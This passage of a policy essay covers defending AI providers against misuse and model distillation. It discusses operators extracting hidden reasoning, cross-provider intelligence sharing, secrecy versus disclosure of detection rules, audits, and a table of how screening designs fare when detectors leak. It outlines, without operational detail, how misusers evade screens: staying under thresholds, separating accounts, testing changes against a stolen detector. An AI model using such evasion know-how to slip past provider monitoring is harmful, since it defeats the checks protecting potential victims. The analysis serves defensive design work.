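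Hiding a model's reasoning can still fail to protect it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who extracted hidden reasoning by manipulating their interactions with its models, without breaking the encryption. The earliest activity OpenAI found was in the first week of July 2026, almost three months before it published its account. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest developers from inspecting it in full when an answer goes wrong.

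### Sharing intelligence between providers

Alternative routes often run through different companies, so one company can't close them all. Suppose a misuser goes to four providers in turn and each takes ten days to detect them, giving them 40 days of access in total. If the first provider warns the others immediately and they recognise the misuser on arrival, the total falls to ten days. The warning is useful only if it contains something the misuser can't easily change. An email address would be of little use, but a verified owner or a recognisable pattern of work could help a lot.

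Even if one provider's features and threshold leak, a misuser who stays below the threshold everywhere can still stand out when providers combine what they know, as with a training run split among cloud companies. The joint advisory recommends comparing activity across AI companies, cloud providers and resellers because distillers spread their work to avoid detection at any single point. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI labs, cloud providers and the authorities.

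But sharing information creates more places it can leak from. If ten organisations hold the same material and each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is 18%. This is a reason to share facts about particular misusers rather than the detector that found them. If those facts leak, the misusers can replace their known accounts and payment details, but nobody learns how to avoid detection.

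Mistakes spread too. If each of four providers wrongly bans a different 0.1% of honest users and they all enforce each other's bans, 0.4% lose access to all four. An appeal to one company may not restore access at the others. Providers can avoid much of this harm by treating a warning as a reason to investigate, though this slows their response. They also need a way to withdraw a warning that turns out to be wrong.

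### Who should know the logic

Publishing a rule in full lets anyone check whether it is fair and whether the provider follows it. Honest customers can also learn what they need to do. Publishing requirements does little harm when the features are hard to fake, and publishing an audit rate may even deter more people. The case for publishing is much weaker for a classifier that misusers can defeat by changing a few words.

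Complete secrecy is easier to defend for information that soon goes out of date, such as today's audit schedule or a signal discovered last week. A provider can say it is accountable to the potential victims of misuse, who would suffer if the signal stopped working. But someone banned under a secret rule can't show that the rule was wrong or misapplied, as the complaints about Russian passports illustrate. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a careful provider from a careless one.

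Disclosure to auditors or governments can help when a company doesn't want to prove a claim in public. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for parts of the campaign against its hidden reasoning but offered no hard evidence. Publishing the evidence might show distillers how OpenAI connects accounts. An independent auditor could examine it privately and say publicly whether it supports the accusation.

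An auditor could also test whether a secret rule wrongly refuses some groups more often than others, and whether the rule still works. Facebook's method would suit the test of whether it still works. Facebook withheld its response from a small group of users who triggered a rule, then compared the results with those for the other users who triggered it. An AI provider could do this for minor violations such as spam, but not for help with weapons. For random audits, an auditor could hold a record of the odds and the draws, and later confirm that the provider hadn't singled anyone out.

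This arrangement has weaknesses. The provider may choose and pay the auditor, every auditor is another possible source of leaks, and a banned customer may still not learn why. Governments have more power to demand corrections, but they have interests in the result. The agencies that published the distillation advisory accuse Chinese companies of threatening American technological leadership, and OpenAI has asked Congress for stricter export controls. A government that can read a provider's screening rules might also press the provider to look for people who are not misusing anything.

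An operator can publish some parts of a screen and keep others secret. In Estornell and colleagues' paper, the agency publishes its scoring formula and audit policy but not which applicants it will audit. Facebook published the general design of its system, with a sample rule, while the system was in use. An AI provider could publish its requirements, penalties, appeal process and error rates, show its current signals and thresholds only to auditors, and release signals once it stops using them.

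### Designs and types of leak

The table adds two leaks that are more serious than the one considered so far. A stolen copy of the detector lets misusers test their changes privately, and a shared method of faking the features means those changes no longer take much effort.

| Design | Features and threshold public | Detector stolen | Cheap way to fake features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly features | Still works | Weaker, as misusers find the cheapest change | Fails until the provider changes the weights |
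| Linking accounts | Weaker, as operators pay to separate accounts | Weaker still, as they can test for remaining links | Fails if separation becomes cheap |
| Random audits | Still work | Still work if investigators don't rely on the detector | Still work if investigators can check the facts |
| Delayed enforcement | Little benefit left | Little benefit left | Only prolongs the harm |
| Layered checks | Still work if other layers use different features | Still work if other layers use different models | Still work if other layers need different fakes |
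| Shared intelligence | Still works | Still works | Weaker, as known misusers can look new |
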